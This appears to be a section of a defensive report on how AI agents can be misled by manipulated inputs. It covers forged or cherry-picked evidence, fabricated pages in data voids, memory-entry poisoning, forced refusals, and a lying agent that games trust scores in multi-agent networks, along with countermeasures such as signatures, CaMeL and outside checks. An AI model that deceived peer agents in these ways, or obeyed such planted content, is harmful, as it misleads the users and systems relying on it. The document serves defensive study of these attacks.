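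*LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that the main problem is missing information rather than manipulation, and that ordinary users will rarely see these falsehoods. This seems right for most questions. NPR found that chatbots failed less often than the first page of an ordinary search. But an attacker who wants to deceive an agent doesn't need to mislead most users and can pick a subject that nobody else has written about, so missing information and manipulation are compatible explanations.

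Blocking known sites may not do much to stop an agent from agreeing with false claims. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites turned up in only one search, compared with 30 of 34 without the list. Claude's answers agreed with the false claim 10 times in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Other sites may have carried the same claims.

### When no honest page exists

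In a data void, a single forged page can win a majority vote, because there may be no honest page to vote against it.

An attacker can even invent a subject so that its own pages are the only sources on it. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026) describes a seller who truthfully states that a product doesn't contain an imaginary substance. An agent comparing products looks up the substance and finds only the seller's planted pages, which link it to a serious disease. To protect its user, the agent then marks down every competitor whose listing doesn't rule the substance out. The attack worked on some of the leading models, and the listing broke none of the marketplace's rules. Simpler versions are already in use. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026), a Chinese television programme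 reported that companies had fabricated promotional articles to influence AI recommendations.

A lack of independent reports can also be evidence against a claim. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye in Ukraine, which it had not. Suppose independent monitors report 80% of real captures within a few weeks, and 2% of captures that did not happen. If they report nothing in that time, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2, and an agent that gave the claim a 50% probability should lower it to 17%. Claude's quoted answer partly followed this reasoning by attributing the claim to Russian state media and saying it had found no independent confirmation. One of Mistral's eight answers to the same question presented the capture as a fact.

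A lack of reports is evidence against a claim only if somebody would normally have reported the event. A dangerous substance in ordinary clothing should appear in the medical literature, so finding nothing there is a reason to doubt the claim. A fault in an obscure piece of software might go unreported even if it were real.

### Misleading an agent with genuine documents

An attacker who chooses what the agent sees may be able to mislead it without forging anything. Suppose several people have scanned the same update with a scanner whose errors vary from run to run, and the attacker shows the agent a single "safe" result whenever there is one. The result is real and the scanner's published error rates are accurate, but the result becomes weaker evidence that the update is safe as the number of scans the attacker can choose from grows. The table assumes the usual prior of 0.8.

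| Scans to choose from | Chance that an unsafe update has a "safe" result to show | Correct likelihood ratio | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.0 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 0.82 |

In every row, an agent that doesn't know about the selection puts the probability that the update is safe at 0.97. With 50 scans of an unsafe update, the attacker will have about five genuine "safe" results to show, and an agent that multiplies their likelihood ratios will be almost certain that the update is safe.

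Removing outliers can't correct for omitted scans, because the remaining reports all agree and none is false. A breakdown point doesn't apply either, since it measures how many observations an attacker has to replace, and here the attacker replaces none. The agent can get the missing evidence that would change its conclusion only by asking for every scan or by choosing at random which ones to read.

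Experiments on selection have found weaker effects than the first headline suggested. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (May 2026) had four open models scroll through social media posts for ten turns before making a decision. Across 2,785 decisions, a one-sided feed could sway an undecided model, in the clearest cases raising one choice from 5% to 100%, but it couldn't overturn a choice the model already favoured.

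The October revision, which has a new title, no longer treats that asymmetry as established. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, gave models 45 short arguments for office work or 45 for remote work, then asked for six decisions on company policy. Each decision had three options, ranging from office-centred to remote. Switching from one set to the other moved the average decision by 0.1 to 0.8 of a step, depending on the model. Reordering the same arguments had no significant effect.

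A warning that the selection might be biased reduced the shift by only 0.025 of a step on average. In three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, the full set of arguments had no significant effect on any decision. Usman cautions that this doesn't prove the agents are robust. The arguments were also synthetic opinions on a single subject, which a sensible reader may give little weight anyway.

The paper offers developers a short test that shows a model five arguments for one side, then five for the other, and measures how much its decisions differ. On three models held out to check the test, it predicted the effect of 45 arguments fairly well. It flagged 9 of the 13 cases with a substantial effect and none of the cases without one. Because it missed four, a model that passes may still be vulnerable.

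Subtler forms of selection can steer a choice without a false statement. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) tested leading models with three of these: default options, suggestions and highlighted information.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets an agent check who issued a document and whether anyone has changed it since. The issuer signs with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. In the forgery formula, a signature lowers *e*, the probability that an attacker controls the report. If signing the scanner's reports cuts *e* from 0.2 to 0.01, the likelihood ratio of a "safe" report rises from 3.0 to 7.4.

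It can't rise above 8, because the scanner still makes its own mistakes. A signature proves who issued a report, not that the report is true. If TASS had signed its report about Volnoye, the signature would have confirmed only that TASS published it, which nobody disputes. Signatures also don't prevent an attacker from choosing which results the agent sees. The attacker can show it five signed "safe" results and leave out the other 45.

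The scanner should sign its verdict together with the exact file it examined and the date. If the signature covers only the word "safe", an attacker can attach last month's signed report to this month's malicious version, much like replaying an old sensor reading.

Requiring signatures excludes most legitimate web pages, because they aren't signed. An agent that reads only signed documents may find no evidence, and an attacker who can strip signatures in transit can force it to stop. C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of how images and videos were made and edited, has the same problem. Software often discards the record when it resizes or shares a file, so a missing record is weak evidence of forgery.

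Signatures help an agent count independent sources only if it already knows which keys to trust. Anyone can create a thousand keys, so a thousand signatures from unknown keys may come from one person.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, a design for agents, divides the work between two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads outside content and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or a verdict, but it can't call any tools. Ordinary software then runs the program. An instruction hidden in a web page reaches only the second model, so the instruction can't add a step to the program.

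The software also uses information-flow control. It labels every value with its origin, and a value calculated from several others inherits all their restrictions. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule might be that text from a web page may never determine who receives a payment.

For the software update, the program would fetch the scanner's report, extract the verdict and install the update if the verdict is "safe". A forged report can't make the agent email its passwords to a stranger, because the program has no such step. But a forged "safe" will make the program install a malicious update while following its steps as written, and a forged "unsafe" will stop it from installing an update.

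Labels narrow this gap. A rule could allow only values from the scanner to trigger an installation, which would rule out forum posts and download pages. The rule wouldn't help if the attacker had taken over the scanner. Labels also do little for an agent that only answers questions, because a false claim in a retrieved document can pass into the answer, and no tool call follows for the software to block.

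The protection can make agents less useful. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues described at the beginning, agents using CaMeL failed most of their ordinary tasks. Those tasks included disputes in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, which is probably the hardest case for a program written in advance. Strict labels also become more restrictive as a task goes on, because one untrusted document makes a whole summary untrusted, and the rules then block any step that depends on the summary.

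### Checks the attacker can't reach

An agent can test a doubtful observation by getting the same information another way. For example, it can compare an update with the version on the vendor's own site. The second observation helps only if the attacker would need separate access to forge it.

Rereading the same material is not an independent check. *Sell Me This Stock*, an ICML paper, studied agents that recommend investments using manipulated tool data. Asking the agents to verify their own work failed because they checked it against the same manipulated data. The digital literacy expert Mike Caulfield told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. This may work when a second search finds new sources or the first reading was careless, but not when an attacker controls everything the agent can find.

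Another check in the same work compared the tool data with what the model had learned in training. With one leading model, this check flagged the manipulation in 99–100% of turns, but the recommendations were no more suitable for the client. *Sell Me This Stock* concludes that the suitability test has to use data the agent can't influence. The result of an outside check should probably also go to the software that carries out the action, so that a failed check blocks the action whatever the agent decides. However, any such block gives an attacker another way to stop the agent.

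### Actions the agent can undo

How sure an agent has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. The threshold of 0.9 for installing an update is right if installing an unsafe one does nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Suppose the agent first installs the update on 50 of its 1,000 computers, watches them for a day, and can restore them if something goes wrong. An unsafe update then does a twentieth of the harm, or 0.45 times as much as blocking a safe one. The trial is worthwhile if the probability that the update is safe exceeds

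$$\frac{0.45}{1+0.45} \approx 0.31$$

At the usual prior of 0.8, the agent can start the trial without consulting anyone. One forged "unsafe" report lowers its belief to 0.47, which is no longer low enough to stop it. One forged "safe" report gets a malicious update onto 50 computers instead of 1,000. The trial makes both attacks harder because it produces an observation that the attacker didn't write.

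These figures depend on the damage showing within a day and the agent being able to reverse it. Malware can lie dormant until the trial is over, and the agent cannot undo the theft of a password. An attacker who forges the telemetry from the 50 computers also controls the new observation. If the update fixes a security hole, the trial leaves the other 950 computers exposed for another day.

Many actions have a reversible version. An agent can save an email as a draft, hold a payment for an hour or move a file to a recycle bin. This slows the agent but leaves time for a person or a second check to intervene.

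### Recovering from a forced stop

Filters can prevent a forced stop only when the defender knows what to look for. Removing a fixed string, as the operator of the Wikipedia agent did, takes one line of code, but a defender can't list every fluent sentence that might make a model stop.

If a forged observation stays in the agent's history, every retry fails for the same reason. A forged entry in long-term memory affects later tasks too. In the threat model of *From Storage to Steering* (2026), the attacker disguises the entry as a user preference, such as always using a certain tool or skipping a certain check.

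The agent should retry from a saved state that predates the stop. Restoring that state also discards legitimate work, and agents that lose earlier tool replies often fail tasks that depend on those replies. If the software records where each entry came from, it can instead delete only the entries from the suspect source.

When the source of a refusal is unknown, the software can run the task with half of the retrieved documents, keep whichever half causes the refusal and repeat. If a single document is responsible, six runs are enough to find it among 64. The method takes more runs if the refusal occurs only sometimes, and it can fail if two documents cause the refusal only together.

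If the software automatically removes pages that trigger a refusal so that it can finish its task, an attacker could suppress a genuine warning by adding refusal-triggering text to the page that contains it. It is safer to keep a record that the page existed and treat its contents as unknown.

An agent with time or spending limits needs a fallback for when it reaches them, such as a simpler method or a person. Otherwise, a delay can stop it entirely. An alert on refusals makes the stop visible. If an agent normally refuses 2% of its tasks and refusals are independent, the chance of five or more refusals in 20 tasks is about 1 in 26,000, so even a simple count would justify alerting someone. Counting refusals separately for each website or tool would also show where to look. This kind of alert would miss a single well-timed refusal.

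### Stubborn agents in a network

When agents discuss a question with one another, each one's messages become observations for the others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied how far a single dishonest agent can sway such a group. They borrowed a model of human opinion from sociology. In each round, agent *i* updates its belief *b* to

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma\, s_i + (1-\gamma)\Big[\alpha\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

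Here *s* is the agent's original belief, *γ* is how strongly it holds that belief, *α* is how slowly it changes its current one, and the weights *w* are how much attention it gives each neighbour. Language models don't calculate any of this, but the equation described their stated beliefs well. When fitted to the first rounds of a discussion, it predicted the last three rounds with an *R*² between 0.77 and 0.97, where 1 would be perfect.

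If the honest agents have no attachment to their original beliefs (*γ* = 0), one agent that never changes its mind eventually converts them all, because in each round every honest agent moves a little towards all the others, including that one.

If agents keep some attachment to their original beliefs, the outcome is a weighted average of everyone's original beliefs, and the attacker's share of the weight depends on its position in the network. The table gives this share when honest agents take half of their final belief from their neighbours and weight each neighbour equally. The last column shows how often the attacker caused a correct agent to become wrong in groups of six, averaged over six models.

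| Attacker's position | Share of the outcome, 6 agents | Share of the outcome, 100 agents | Measured success, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub that all messages pass through | 58% | 51% | 65% |
| Member of a group in which everyone talks to everyone | 31% | 2% | 33% |
| Outer member connected only to the hub | 23% | 1% | 24% |

The shares and the success rates follow the same order, but they measure different things, so the close match is partly luck. Adding honest agents dilutes an attacker's influence in the last two rows but hardly affects an attacker at the hub. Many current systems have a hub because a coordinating agent hands out work and collects the results. If a hundred agents get all their information about the world through that coordinator, they amount to little more than one source.

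Telling honest agents to be more stubborn or more persuasive reduced the attacker's success for most models. But it also makes agreement harder to reach when the evidence is unclear, and a stubborn agent that is wrong can mislead the group even without an attacker.

Abedini and colleagues preferred to adjust how much attention the agents give one another. The system's owner asks questions with known answers, scores each agent, and attaches the scores to its messages. In one version the owner asks ten questions at the start and fixes the scores after that. In another the owner checks a random 20% of the real questions. The table shows the attacker's success rate, including when the attacker answers the opening questions correctly and lies afterwards.

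| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lies, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Always lies, random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Always lies, opening test | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Passes the test, then lies, opening test | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Passes the test, then lies, both defences | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

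The opening test worked very well against an attacker who always lied. But when an attacker passed the test and then lied, the other agents followed it because of its high score, and every model did worse than with no defence. Adding random checks undid much of this harm, but three of the five models were still easier to mislead than they had been without scores.

Like the other outside checks, this defence needs somebody to supply answers that the attacker can't change. That is easy for the multiple-choice questions in these tests and much harder for questions such as whether a new update is safe. Random checks work best against an agent that lies often. At a check rate of 20%, an agent that lies ten times has about an 11% chance of avoiding every check, while one that is honest until it lies about a single valuable decision has an 80% chance.
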